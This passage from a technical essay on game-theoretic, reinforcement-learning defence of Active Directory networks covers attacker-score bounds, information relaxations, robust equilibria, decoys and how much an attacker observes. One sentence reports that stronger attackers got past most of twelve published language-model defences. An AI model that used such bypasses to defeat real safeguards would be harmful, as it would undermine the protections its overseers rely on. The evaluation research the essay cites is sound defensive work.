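*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) proves that, when the leader changes only the rewards, the number of samples needed grows roughly as ε⁻², where ε is the permitted squared size of the remaining gradient. The previous best rate was ε⁻³, so a tenfold tighter tolerance now requires about 100 times as many samples instead of 1,000. The proof assumes that the follower's optimum is locally isolated at every point the algorithm visits, since otherwise the follower's response could jump. It also guarantees only a near-stationary point, where small changes help little, so a far better configuration may exist elsewhere.

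In *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026) optimise the leader against whatever policy a fixed training algorithm returns, because the exact best response of a follower with constraints may be neither unique nor stable. To make this differentiable, they replace each reward in training with a random number that has the same mean. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, for example, a reward of 1 becomes +2 with probability 3/4 and −2 with probability 1/4. The leader's parameters then affect only these probabilities, so the gradient can be computed without differentiating through the training. If both levels have the same tolerance ε, the number of samples grows as ε⁻⁸, so a tenfold tighter tolerance requires a hundred million times as many samples. A defender using this method would also be minimising the score of a trained attacker,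 without a bound on the worst case.

### Why whole blocks do not fit

A full block requires a failure probability of 1, where the gradient formulas are undefined. The formula of Kudo and colleagues requires the gradient of log P for every transition, and the calculation in the numerical example above divided by 1 − x, which is impossible at x = 1. In practice, an attacker never gets past a fully blocked edge in training, so its experience contains no information about how much reopening the edge would harm the defender.

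A defender could let the strength of each block vary between 0 and 1 and round at the end. Suppose an attacker can try only one of two routes, each of which works with probability 0.9, and the defender has one block to divide between them. With a share x on the first route and 1 − x on the second, the achievable reward is

V* = 0.9 × max(1 − x, x)

The minimum of V* is 0.45, at x = 0.5. V* has no derivative there, because its slope jumps from −0.9 to +0.9 as the attacker's best response switches from one route to the other. Such ties between routes are common at the optimum, because a defender who can adjust blocks gradually keeps weakening the attacker's best route until another is just as good. Rounding x to 0 or 1 raises the attacker's success probability back to 0.9.

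Some defences do come in degrees. Requiring longer passwords raises p_f on certain edges, and closer monitoring raises p_d. Gradient methods should suit a defender dividing a budget among such measures, although ties between routes would still cause problems.

Only the generator from Zhang and colleagues' work carries over to defences that block whole edges. It adjusts the probability of proposing each wall, so it never needs a partial wall, and it could propose edges in the same way until the budget runs out. The obstacle is the computation needed to evaluate each proposal. Their largest maze has 64 cells and ran on ordinary PCs, whereas a single run on the largest Active Directory graph took more than five days. A generator for attack graphs would have to rely on a critic's scores, as the evolutionary search does, so the critic's errors would affect its proposals too.

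### A leader that keeps moving

*Convex-Concave Zero-Sum Markov Stackelberg Games* (Goktas, Prakash and Greenwald, 2024) proves a stronger guarantee than convergence to a stationary point, but only for a restricted class of games. The leader acts at every step, and the follower sees each action before replying. The algorithm trains the follower in an inner loop, then updates the leader's policy by a small step against the trained follower. It comes within ε + δ of a Stackelberg equilibrium, where δ is the inner loop's tolerance, and the number of gradient evaluations needed grows roughly as 1/(ε²δ²). Halving both ε and δ therefore takes about 16 times as many evaluations.

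The theorem requires transition probabilities that vary smoothly with both players' actions and a worst-case value that is convex in the leader's parameters, meaning that a mixture of two choices is never worse for the leader than the average result of the two. Whole-edge blocking doesn't allow such mixtures, so the convexity condition can't be applied. The midpoint between blocking edges 1 and 2 and blocking edges 3 and 4 would half-block all four edges, which the defender cannot do.

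Goktas and colleagues tested their algorithm on a reach-avoid game between two simulated cars with constant speed and a limited turning angle. The follower, called the protagonist, tries to reach a target area within 50 steps, and the leader, called the antagonist, tries to catch it first. The cars' turning breaks one of the theorem's assumptions, so the algorithm's guarantee doesn't cover this game. The researchers trained three pairs of neural networks to drive the cars. The first pair trained with the leader moving first, the second with simultaneous moves, and the third in a pure chase with the leader moving first. They then matched protagonists with antagonists from different pairs. The table gives the protagonist's average number of wins in 50 games.

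| Antagonist's training | Leader-first protagonist | Simultaneous-move protagonist |
|---|---|---|
| Reach-avoid, leader first | 49.2 | 9.6 |
| Reach-avoid, simultaneous | 42.2 | 30.4 |
| Pure chase, leader first | 50 | 0 |

The protagonist from the leader-first game did better against every antagonist. It also won 62 of 100 games against a handwritten defender that always steers towards it, while the other protagonist won none. The order of moves may not be the only reason, because the program removed unsafe moves from the protagonist's options in the leader-first game. Goktas and colleagues suggest that this masking helped it learn.

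The results for the leader are the opposite. Against the stronger protagonist, the antagonist trained with simultaneous moves lost 42.2 games out of 50, while the two trained to move first lost 49.2 and 50. A defender choosing among these three by the worst case would choose the one not trained as a leader. The weaker protagonist's games against only the two antagonists trained to move first would have given the opposite impression, because it won 9.6 games against one and none against the other.

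## How close a trained attacker's score comes to the worst case

In the driving game, a weak opponent made the wrong antagonist look safest. A network defender could be misled in the same way, because it uses the trained attacker's score to estimate V*(e), the maximum achievable reward, and on the larger graphs nobody can compute V*(e) to check the estimate.

### What a score bounds

Once training stops, the attacker's policy π stays fixed, and the share of simulated attacks that succeed is an unbiased estimate of J(e, π). Since J(e, π) ≤ V*(e), a long enough simulation gives a lower bound on the achievable reward, however the attacker came by its policy. For n independent attacks with a true success probability p, the standard error is

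√( p(1 − p) / n )

Goel and colleagues simulate 5,000 attacks on a plan, which gives a standard error of 0.70 percentage points at p = 0.41 and 0.57 at p = 0.20. If 2,050 of the 5,000 attacks succeed, the defender can be 95% confident that V*(e) is at least 39.9%, but it could still be 45% or even 90%. Simulating 100,000 attacks would reduce the standard error at p = 0.41 to 0.16 points, but it would not narrow the gap between J(e, π) and V*(e), which is harder to reduce.

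A critic's prediction can be too low or too high, so it doesn't bound the reward an attacker can achieve. In the three-edge example, an attacker can achieve a reward of 0.61 when edge b is blocked, but a critic might predict 0.52 or 0.70. The low prediction makes the plan look safer than it is, while the high one may lead the defender to reject the best plan available. The defender can use a critic to guide the search, but any claim about the final plan must be based on simulated attacks.

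Those attacks must also be new, because the lowest of many noisy scores tends to be too low, whether the scores come from simulations or a critic. With 5,000 attacks on each of 20 equally good plans, the lowest score would be about 1.3 points too low on average. The 2023 procedure avoids this because it starts its final simulations only after the defender has picked a plan.

### Why the search finds blind spots

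New simulations correct for luck, but not for anything the attacker failed to learn. Suppose a trained attacker in the three-edge example always starts with edge a when a is open, and otherwise plays well. It scores 0.775 with a blocked and 0.61 with b blocked, which are the true values. With c blocked, it tries a and then b, and scores 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.60. The defender therefore blocks c and expects to hold the attacker to 0.60. But an attacker who starts with b when c is blocked succeeds with probability 0.75. More simulations of the trained attacker would not reveal this, because they only estimate its own score of 0.60.

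Write g(e) = V*(e) − J(e, π) for the attacker's shortfall in configuration e. The defender minimises V*(e) − g(e), so a plan can come first because its achievable reward is low or because the attacker's shortfall is large. Let e′ be the plan with the lowest score and e* the plan that is truly best. Then V*(e′) − g(e′) ≤ V*(e*) − g(e*), which rearranges to

V*(e′) − V*(e*) ≤ g(e′) − g(e*)

The left side is what the defender loses by choosing the wrong plan. If the attacker fell short by the same amount under every plan, the right side would be zero and even a poor attacker would lead the defender to the best plan. The loss arises because the shortfall varies between plans. In the example, the right side is 0.15 and the loss is 0.14.

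Because g(e*) is never negative, the lowest score also can't exceed V*(e*). A defender who scores every plan exactly with a weak attacker will therefore report a figure no higher than the true worst case of any plan, and a weaker attacker will make that figure look better.

In a game with three edges, a learner would soon discover that b should come first, but on a graph with 111 routes, a good attack may depend on several unlikely choices in a row. If the actor makes each of three such choices with probability 0.05, all three occur about once in 8,000 attacks, and each of those attacks gives a reward of only 0 or 1. A plan that closes the routes the attacker uses most may leave it with routes it has hardly tried, so neither the actor nor the critic has learned how dangerous they are. Training against the plans in the population corrects some of this, but it does least for the plans that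 entered last.

### Exact values for 500 computers

On the 500-computer graph, dynamic programming gives the exact values of both the chosen plan and the optimal one, so the gap between them can be measured. Goel and colleagues published this comparison for their two value-network attackers, averaging each figure over ten graph instances. The attackers' scores come from simulated attacks, with 100,000 per plan for the plain network and 25,000 for the graph network.

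| | Independent | Positive correlation | Negative correlation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network: attacker's score | 87.96% | 84.77% | 84.50% | 85.74% |
| Plain network: exact value of the same plans | 90.49% | 84.80% | 84.46% | 86.58% |
| Graph network: attacker's score | 89.74% | 84.84% | 84.68% | 86.42% |
| Graph network: exact value of the same plans | 89.78% | 84.86% | 84.58% | 86.40% |
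| Exact optimum over all plans | 89.73% | 84.78% | 84.45% | 86.32% |

The plain network's result with independent probabilities is a clear case of selection error. Its attacker scored 87.96%, but the best attacker would have succeeded 90.49% of the time against the same plans, a difference of 2.53 points. No choice of plans could have brought the best attacker below 89.73%, so the reported score was 1.77 points lower than anything the defender could have achieved. The plans themselves were only 0.76 points worse than the optimum.

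The average also does not show how the 2.53-point shortfall was distributed across the ten instances. It could be two or three points on every instance, or about 25 points on one and nothing on the other nine. The difference would matter a great deal to a defender with a single network.

With correlated probabilities, the plain network's attacker came within 0.04 points of the exact value. The graph network's attacker came within 0.10 points under all three assumptions. Two scores are slightly above the exact value, which no policy can exceed in expectation. Sampling error explains this, since the graph network's largest excess, 0.10 points, is about 1.4 standard errors.

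It is doubtful how far this accuracy extends to larger networks. The reduced 500-computer graph has 24 routes and only four nodes where the attacker's way forward splits. At 4,000 computers there are 111 routes and 37 such nodes, which raises the upper bound on the number of states from about 3 × 10^11 to about 10^53. Training can cover much of what matters at 500 computers, but only a tiny fraction at 4,000.

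### Two attackers against the same plans

On networks of more than 500 computers, researchers can at least compare attackers with each other. The random plans used earlier as a rough baseline come from such a test, in which Goel and colleagues trained two attackers against the same ten plans on each graph. They trained the plain value network for 2,000 epochs and PPO for 150, then simulated 5,000 attacks on each plan. A higher score means a better attacker and a tighter lower bound on the worst case.

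| Computers | Attacker | Independent | Positive correlation | Negative correlation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | PPO | 88.01% | 86.58% | 89.37% | 87.98% |
| 500 | Value network | 87.57% | 86.08% | 89.28% | 87.64% |
| 1,000 | PPO | 54.99% | 48.21% (300 epochs) | 52.69% | 51.96% |
| 1,000 | Value network | 53.52% | 48.32% | 52.15% | 51.33% |
| 2,000 | PPO | 45.28% (300 epochs) | 56.41% | 42.43% (300 epochs) | 48.04% |
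| 2,000 | Value network | 45.11% | 56.29% | 42.39% | 47.93% |

Near a success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 0.7 points for one plan and 0.22 for the average of ten. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.3. PPO's lead of 1.47 points with 1,000 computers and independent probabilities is therefore real, at least for these two trained attackers. On the 2,000-computer graph, its leads of 0.04 to 0.17 points could easily be luck. These standard errors don't account for luck in training, since another run of either algorithm could learn a different policy.

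In three of the nine settings, PPO at first did slightly worse and got twice the training, as in the comparison of final plans. It then moved ahead in two of them but stayed behind in the third, at 48.21% against 48.32%, despite the article's claim in a note on these settings that PPO wins given enough time. The uneven training hardly matters to a defender, who should use the higher score because both are lower bounds on the worst case. The improvement from extra training matters more, because it suggests that 150 epochs had not brought the attacker to its limit.

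Both attackers work from the same reduced graph and the same state encoding, so they may overlook the same attacks. Close agreement between them therefore does not show that either is near the best response.

In the 500-computer rows with independent probabilities, PPO scored 88.01% against random plans, but the exact calculation found that the best attacker scores 89.73% even against the best plans. If both figures refer to the same graph instances, PPO fell at least 1.7 points short of the best attacker's score against the random plans, and the value network fell at least 2.2 points short. The ten random plans may instead come from instances that happen to be harder to attack. Dynamic programming could have settled the question at this size, but Goel and colleagues do not report exact values for the random plans. PPO is the only attacker they ran on the 4,000-computer graph, and no one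 has published a comparison of its score with an exact value on any graph.

These rows also show that being "less than 1% away from the optimal" is not a demanding test on this graph. Random plans hold the PPO attacker to 87.98% on average and the optimum is 86.32%, so the best plan improves on a random one by only about two points. On the larger graphs, where careful choice seems to be worth 11 to 19 points, an uneven shortfall in the attacker's score could lead the defender to choose a much worse plan.

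### Testing the final plan with stronger attackers

Once the defender has chosen a plan, it can train an attacker against that plan for far longer than the search could train against each candidate. This new attacker should start from random weights and train only on the final plan. The search favoured that plan partly because the old attacker did badly against it, but the new attacker's shortfall from the worst case does not have this selection bias. Each training run with a different random seed gives a lower bound on the worst-case score, and the highest bound is the most informative. Simulating the highest-scoring attacker again removes the small upward bias from picking the highest score.

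If the new attacker scores much higher, the defender may want to resume the search with it. The resulting plan will then have been selected against the new attacker as well, so it needs to be tested against another one.

More training with the same algorithm may only repeat the same mistake. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues studied this problem in poker and other games. A strategy's exploitability is how much the best possible opponent can gain against it. They fix the strategy, which turns the game into a single-player environment, and train an opponent that combines reinforcement learning with a search through possible continuations. The trained opponent's winnings are a lower bound on what the best possible opponent could win.

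In small games whose exact exploitability is known, the neural-network version found 94% to 97% of it in Liar's Dice and 86% to 93% in Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker. Timbers and colleagues then compared their learned opponent with local best response, an older method that looks a few moves ahead using a handwritten rule. They tested both against three deliberately bad strategies for two-player Texas Hold'em, whose exploitability they could work out analytically. The table gives winnings in big blinds (the larger of poker's two forced bets) per game.

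| Strategy under attack | Exact | Learned opponent | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Random play | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Each method found nearly all of the worst-case loss in one case where the other missed about a third of it. The handwritten rule assumes that the opponent always calls, which explains its success in the second row and perhaps its failure in the third. Relying on either method alone would have badly underestimated how much an attacker could win against one of these strategies, but running both and keeping the higher figure would have come within about 1% of the worst case every time. Giving an attacker more options is no substitute for running both methods. Timbers and colleagues note that local best response sometimes won more when it could only fold or call than when it could also make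 two kinds of bet.

For attack graphs, a defender could run PPO, a value network and a tree search against the same plan. The defender could also compare their scores with that of the best committed path, because a trained attacker that scores below it has not finished learning. Another option is to use several attackers during the search for a plan, so that a plan can seem safer than it is only if all of them share a weakness. *ApproxED* (2023) does something similar for games with continuous moves. It searches for strategies that minimise an estimate of exploitability, and one of its two methods gets this estimate from an ensemble of learned best responses. It outperformed earlier methods in its tests, but selection error remains possible because it still minimises an estimate.

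Timbers and colleagues also suggest recording how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win. A chess program with one obscure weakness and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable in the worst case, but the first is much harder to beat. Two network plans with the same V*(e) could also differ in how much training an attacker needs to exploit them.

Weak tests can also be a problem outside network security. In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested twelve published defences for language models with stronger attackers and got past most of them. Most of the original evaluations had reported very few successful attacks.

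### An upper bound from foreknowledge

Better attackers can only raise the lower bound. To say that a plan holds every attacker below some figure, the defender needs an upper bound. *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (Brown, Smith and Sun, 2010) describes a general way to get one. The method gives the decision-maker information that would normally arrive only later. The decision-maker can always ignore this information, so the best result with it is at least as high as the best result without it. The relaxed problem is also often much easier to solve.

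In the extreme case, the attacker knows in advance how every attempt would turn out. This gives the same value as the earlier bound, which was calculated as if detection were harmless. The table shows that value alongside the trained attacker's scores in the three-edge example.

| Edge blocked | Trained attacker that starts with a | True V*(e) | Attacker who knows every outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
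| a | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| b | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.775 |
| c | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A defender who can't compute the third column still knows that the attacker can score at most somewhere between 0.60 and 0.75 if c is blocked, and between 0.61 and 0.775 if b is blocked. Blocking a is certainly worse than blocking c, but the defender can't tell from these bounds whether b or c is better. Choosing the lowest upper bound means blocking c. That is the wrong choice, but the defender can be sure the attacker won't score above 0.75, whereas the trained attacker's score alone would have wrongly suggested a limit of 0.60.

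Brown and colleagues warn that such bounds are often quite weak, and Balseiro and Brown (2019) attribute the weakness to the value of perfect information in some problems. Knowing which attempts will set off an alarm would help an intruder a lot. Suppose there are five separate three-edge routes to Domain Admin, and every edge succeeds with probability 0.8, fails with probability 0.1 and leads to detection with probability 0.1. The best attacker without this knowledge succeeds with probability 0.68, but an attacker who knows every outcome in advance succeeds with probability 0.97, so the bound is almost useless.

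The method also allows partial foreknowledge. In an option-pricing problem, Brown and colleagues reveal future interest rates and volatilities but keep the stock price hidden. On an attack graph, one can reveal which attempts would fail and keep detections hidden. Every remaining edge then either succeeds or ends the attack, with success probability

q = p_s / (p_s + p_d)

This attacker cannot try again after a setback, so it has no use for contingency plans. It takes the path with the highest product of q values, which Dijkstra's algorithm finds. The defender draws the failures at random many times, computes the best path for each draw and averages the results.

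With b blocked in the three-edge example, a fails with probability 0.2, and the attacker then uses c, which succeeds with probability 0.55. Otherwise a has q = 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, which is better than c. The bound is 0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.61, which is the true value. It is also exact for the other two blocks, so the defender would correctly choose b. On the open six-edge network from the exact calculations, where V* is 0.616, partial foreknowledge gives a bound of 0.623 and full foreknowledge gives 0.687. With the five separate routes, the bound falls from 0.97 to 0.70.

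The gap will be wider where failures tend to come late on a route, since an attacker who foresees them avoids the risk of being detected on the way. Even so, one shortest-path computation per draw is feasible on a graph with 45,780 edges, and a few thousand draws would take far less compute than training a PPO attacker for five days. Goel and colleagues report trained attackers' scores on their larger graphs but no upper bounds.

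Brown and colleagues' other tool is a penalty on the attacker's use of foreknowledge. One method, which Haugh and Kogan developed for options and Brown and colleagues generalise, builds the penalty from an approximate value function, such as a critic. After each attempt, the defender takes the critic's value for the state the attacker reached, subtracts the average of the critic's values over the attempt's possible outcomes, and deducts the result from the attacker's reward. For an attacker without foreknowledge, these deductions average zero, so its expected reward is unchanged and the bound stays valid however wrong the critic is.

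A critic's prediction is not itself a bound, but it can help produce one even when it is inaccurate. In the three-edge example with b blocked again, suppose the attacker knows every outcome and the critic puts the attacker's chance of success after a failure on a at 0.20 instead of the true 0.55. The average critic value for trying a first is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.54. When a would succeed or lead to detection, starting with a yields 0.54 after the penalty and starting with c yields 0.55, so the attacker chooses c. When a would fail, trying a and then c yields 0.89. The bound is therefore 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.89 = 0.618, compared with 0.775 without the penalty.

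The penalty depends on the order of attempts, so the defender has to find the attacker's best sequence for each draw of outcomes. On a graph with 35 routes, this may mean searching through up to 2^35 (about 34 billion) combinations of tried and untried routes. Partial foreknowledge without a penalty looks more practical for large graphs.

An upper bound on the attacker's value under one plan doesn't show whether another plan would be much better. To determine that, the defender needs a lower bound that holds for every plan. The committed-attacker game that Guo and colleagues solve exactly provides one. An adaptive attacker can copy a committed one, so the lowest committed value over all plans can't exceed the lowest V*(e). In the three-edge example, the lowest committed value is 0.50. Blocking b gives an upper bound of 0.61, so no other plan could lower the attacker's value by more than a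 further 0.11.

### Attackers who are only nearly optimal

Real intruders also make mistakes, and a separate line of research studies how a leader should prepare for a follower whose reply is slightly suboptimal. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, let the follower choose any reply whose value is less than δ below the maximum, and assume that it picks the one that hurts the leader most. The leader then chooses the strategy that is best under this assumption. The same analysis applies whether the follower misread the leader's move or its training stopped too early.

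In the Active Directory game this extra caution changes nothing, because the attacker's gain is the defender's loss, so the best response is also the most harmful of all replies within δ of the best. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) likewise finds that the leader's commitment stays robust in a zero-sum game when the follower knows it only from a limited number of observations. The Active Directory defender's problem is instead that the simulated attacker makes mistakes that the real one may not.

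Allowing for a slightly suboptimal intruder becomes important when the company and the intruder value targets differently. Suppose that under plan X the intruder's best route leads to a test server, which is worth 0.50 to the intruder and loses the company 0.1. A second route leads to the payroll server, which is worth 0.48 to the intruder and loses the company 0.9. Under plan Y the best route is worth 0.50 to the intruder and loses the company 0.3, and every other route is worth less than 0.40 to the intruder. If the company assumes the intruder always takes the best route, it chooses X. If the intruder may take any route within δ = 0.05 of the best, the company could lose 0.9 under X but only 0.3 under Y, so it should choose Y.

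Gan and colleagues prove that a robust equilibrium exists for every δ above zero and that, under a mild condition on the game, the payoff the leader gives up shrinks in proportion to δ when δ is small. This requires a leader who can randomise, and so can shift the probabilities slightly until the dangerous reply becomes unattractive. A company that has to choose between X and Y can't make such small adjustments, and it loses 0.2 by moving to Y even if δ is only 0.021. Approximating the robust strategy to high accuracy is also NP-hard for any fixed δ.

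One advantage of a fixed configuration is that, for almost all follower payoffs, it has a single best reply, as *Pure or Unstable* (2026) shows for any non-random move by the leader. A small enough mistake by the follower therefore cannot change its choice. How small the mistake must be depends on the payoff gap between the best reply and the next best. Under plan X this gap is two points, less than the 2.53 points by which the plain network's attacker fell short on the 500-computer graph.

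## What the attacker is assumed to see

A trained attacker can fall short because it learned badly. A real intruder can also fall short because it does not know what it is up against. The Active Directory game rules out this kind of ignorance by making several assumptions that are easy to mistake for one:

- The attacker sees the configuration, so it knows which edges the defender has blocked.
- The attacker knows each edge's probabilities of success, failure and detection, or can sample them.
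- The attacker can practise without limit before the real attack.
- The attacker knows whether the network contains decoys, and where they are.

Any of these assumptions can hold without the others. For example, a disgruntled employee may know the permissions thoroughly but not know which logs the security team reads.

### Scanning and rehearsal

Goel and colleagues defend full observation by pointing to SharpHound, the tool that collects the data for BloodHound's graphs. This argument is good for revoked access rights, because revoking a right removes the edge from the directory, so later scans produce a graph without it. The argument is weaker for edges that the defender blocks by surveillance, because a list of permissions doesn't show who is watching. The list also omits password strength and the chance that an alarm goes off.

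Full observation is also the cautious assumption. Like foreknowledge, a clearer view can only help the attacker, so V*(e) is an upper bound on what less informed attackers can achieve in configuration e. A company that overstates the attacker's knowledge will overestimate its risk, which is usually safer than underestimating it.

The assumption that the attacker can practise without limit is harder to justify. Goel and colleagues train their attacker over millions of attempts, but on their graphs an attempt on an average edge leads to detection with probability 0.1, so an intruder practising on the live network could expect to be caught by about the tenth attempt.

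An intruder could instead copy the graph and practise offline, where nobody is watching. But the copy would not include failure or detection probabilities, so the intruder would have to guess them. Practising with wrong guesses can teach the intruder the wrong plan. In the three-edge example with b blocked, the intruder's probability of success falls from 0.61 to 0.55 if overrating c leads the intruder to try it before a. Experience with other networks should improve the guesses. Ngo (2026) notes in *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* that methods that work against one Active Directory often transfer to others.

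### When it helps to hide a block

Suppose the defender blocks b in the three-edge example and keeps this secret. The attacker follows its usual order and tries b first. The attempt fails, but a blocked edge carries no risk of detection, so the attacker goes on to a and then c and succeeds with probability 0.61. It would have done just as well if it had known about the block.

For any number of parallel edges, the best order in which to try them depends on each edge's ratio s / (1 − f), where s is its success probability and f its failure probability. If the attacker thinks an edge is blocked with probability q, the chance that an attempt succeeds falls to (1 − q)s and the chance that it ends the attack falls to (1 − q)(1 − f). The ratio and the best order stay the same, so one fixed list of attempts is a best response to every possible set of blocks.

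Hiding a block starts to help the defender when the attacker has to take a risk to reach it. In the up-and-down network from the proofs, an attacker who sees which branch is blocked succeeds with probability 0.9. An attacker who tries the blocked branch first has to take the risky first step twice, and succeeds with probability 0.81. If the defender chooses which branch to block by a secret coin toss, the attacker's average probability of success is 0.855.

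Longer branches make the secret more valuable. With five such steps before the last edge, an informed attacker succeeds with probability 0.9^5, or about 0.59, while one who has to guess succeeds with probability 0.59 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59), or about 0.47.

### Traps on the three edges

Unlike a block, a decoy penalises an attacker for trying it. Suppose the defender can turn one of the three edges into a decoy that detects any attacker that tries it. An informed attacker avoids the decoy, so its success probability is the same as if the defender had blocked that edge. An unsuspecting attacker tries the edges in the usual order of b, a, c until it succeeds or is detected.

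| Edge with the trap | Informed attacker | Unsuspecting attacker |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.775 | 0.50 |
| b | 0.61 | 0 |
| c | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The trap on b works so well against the unsuspecting attacker because b looks like the safest edge. The trap on c catches only attackers who have already failed on the other two edges and have nothing left to win.

Between these two attackers is one who knows that there is a trap but not where it is. Suppose the defender tosses a coin to decide between a and b, and the attacker knows this much and no more:

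- Trying b first is fatal half the time. Otherwise the trap is on a, and the attacker can use b and then c, which gives 0.5 × 0.775 = 0.39.
- Trying a first gives 0.5 × 0.61 = 0.31 by the same reasoning.
- Trying c first gives 0.55, because c is certainly not a trap.

The attacker chooses c and succeeds with probability 0.55, compared with 0.61 when it can see the best trap. It never goes near the trap, which works by deterring it from using the two edges that would have allowed a second try.

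The defender can do much better by putting the trap on a with probability 0.311, on b with 0.395 and on c with 0.294, so that no edge is safe for the attacker. Starting with c gives the attacker 0.55 × 0.706 = 0.388. Using b and then c gives 0.775 × 0.311 + 0.5 × 0.294, which is also 0.388, and so does using a and then c. No other plan does better, so a secret trap at these odds holds the attacker to about 0.39.

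### Why a coin toss needs a secret

None of this works if the attacker sees how the coin landed. Write p(e) for the probability that the defender picks configuration e. An attacker who sees e plays the best response to it, so the defender's average loss is

sum over e of p(e) × V*(e) ≥ min over e of V*(e)

An average cannot be lower than its smallest member. With a visible trap on a or b by a coin toss, the attacker averages (0.775 + 0.61) / 2 = 0.69, and the defender would have done better to choose b outright. An attacker who knows only the odds must use one policy against all the configurations at once, and

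max over π of sum over e of p(e) × J(e, π) ≤ sum over e of p(e) × V*(e)

The difference between the two sides of this second inequality is how much the defender gains by keeping the secret. Randomising over decoys can help while intruders cannot recognise them, but randomising over access rights does not help if intruders scan the directory before they choose a route.

Moving target defence tries to keep the configuration secret by changing it faster than the attacker can learn it. In *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* (Li, Shen and Zheng, 2020), the defender switches between system configurations at random, for example by changing the operating system or the programming language of an application. The attacker knows the switching probabilities, the length of each period and the previous configuration. Only the current configuration is hidden. Li and colleagues regard this as the worst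 case for the defender, and argue that a persistent attacker would work out the switching strategy by probing even if the defender didn't announce it.

In a made-up example, a period lasts ten hours, an attack takes three hours to work, and the attacker gains one unit for each hour of control. The two possible configurations are equally likely, and each requires a different attack. An attacker who knows the current configuration gains seven units, while one who must guess gains 3.5 on average. Shorter periods would reduce both figures, but the defender incurs a penalty for every switch, so in the model the defender chooses when to switch as well as the probability of each configuration.

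### When the attacker's view is blurred

Economists have studied imperfect observation for longer, mostly in games where moving first is an advantage, which are not zero-sum. In one example, a company can pay 2 for a guard, and an intruder either attacks or stays away. The table lists the company's payoff first, then the intruder's.

| | Intruder attacks | Intruder stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | 5, −1 | 8, 0 |
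| No guard | 6, 3 | 10, 0 |

Whatever the intruder does, the company is better off without the guard. If the two sides choose at the same time, the company posts no guard, the intruder attacks, and the company gets 6. If the company posts a guard first and the intruder can see it, the intruder stays away and the company gets 8.

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the advantage of committing first. Suppose the intruder misreads the situation 1% of the time. If the company is certain to hire the guard, an intruder who sees no guard should conclude that it has misread the situation and stay away. But then the company can dismiss the guard and get 10, so hiring the guard for certain cannot be an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium without randomisation, the company hires no guard and the intruder attacks. *Sequential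 Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) gives the conditions of Bagwell's theorem: the actions and signals are finite in number, the players do not randomise, and the same set of signals can occur whatever the leader does.

*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. The guard example also has such an equilibrium, in which the company hires the guard 99.7% of the time and the intruder attacks about half the time when it sees no guard. The company's payoff is then 7.98, almost the full 8. *Signaling Games with Costly Monitoring* (2023) reports that another reply, by Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger in 1996, found that the noisy and noiseless games can be compared in normal form, where each game is a table of complete strategies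 and their payoffs.

The 2026 paper relaxes a different condition. In its version of the game, where two firms choose quantities, the follower can misread the leader's quantity only by a limited amount, so it can rule out quantities far from the signal it receives. The leader keeps an advantage if the noise is small enough. A network scan that occasionally misses an edge fits Bagwell's condition better than this one, because any edge might be missing from the results.

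The attacker may also incur a cost by looking. In *The Fragility of Commitment*, Morgan and Vardy (2013) found that in many standard games a small cost of observing the leader gives the same equilibrium payoffs as no observation at all. A follower who is sure what the leader has done won't incur the cost of checking, and a leader whom nobody checks has no reason to keep its commitment. The guard example is an exception. If looking costs the intruder 0.03, there is an equilibrium in which the company hires the guard 99% of the time, the intruder looks half the time, and the company still gets 8.

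*Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports a laboratory experiment in which people played four versions of a game like Bagwell's, each with a different quality of signal. Experienced players did not behave as his theorem predicts.

The Active Directory defender has little to fear from any of this. In a zero-sum game the defender gains nothing from being seen, so it loses nothing when the attacker's view gets worse. In the up-and-down network, suppose the defender chooses the blocked branch by a coin toss and the attacker's scan points to the open branch with probability α. An attacker who follows the scan succeeds with probability

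0.9α + 0.81(1 − α) = 0.81 + 0.09α

This is 0.90 for a perfect scan, 0.891 for one that is right nine times in ten, and 0.855 for a useless one. Bagwell's problem could return with deterrence, because a company that hopes to send intruders elsewhere needs them to see its defences and believe what they see.

### Limited surveillance

An attacker can learn a fixed configuration from one complete scan, but learning the probabilities used in a randomised defence takes repeated observation, which real attackers may not do. *Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (2012), by An and co-authors, therefore models an attacker who starts with a prior belief about the defender's strategy and updates it after a limited number of observations.

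A strategy that is ideal against a perfectly informed attacker can do badly against one who sees only a sample of the defender's moves. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* includes an example in which the leader's ideal strategy is to play each of two moves half the time, but the advantage of committing to it disappears once the follower has to estimate the odds. The ideal odds are often those that leave the follower indifferent between replies, so a small error in the estimate changes the reply. In another of the paper's examples, the leader gains from being poorly observed, and this gain shrinks exponentially with the number of observations.

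A tie causes trouble, for example, when a company guards a gate on exactly half of all days, chosen at random, and an intruder will stay away if the gate seems to be guarded at least half the time. An intruder who watches for 11 days has a 50% chance of seeing a guard on five days or fewer and attacking. If the company guards the gate 70% of the time, that chance falls to about 8%.

Wildlife rangers face this problem for real. De Nittis and Trovò explain that poachers strike often, put little effort into each attack and generally do not watch the patrols for long. Even people who know the odds may not use them as a calculation would. In experiments with human subjects, researchers fitted a curve that turns a patrol probability p into the weight a person seems to give it:

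f(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

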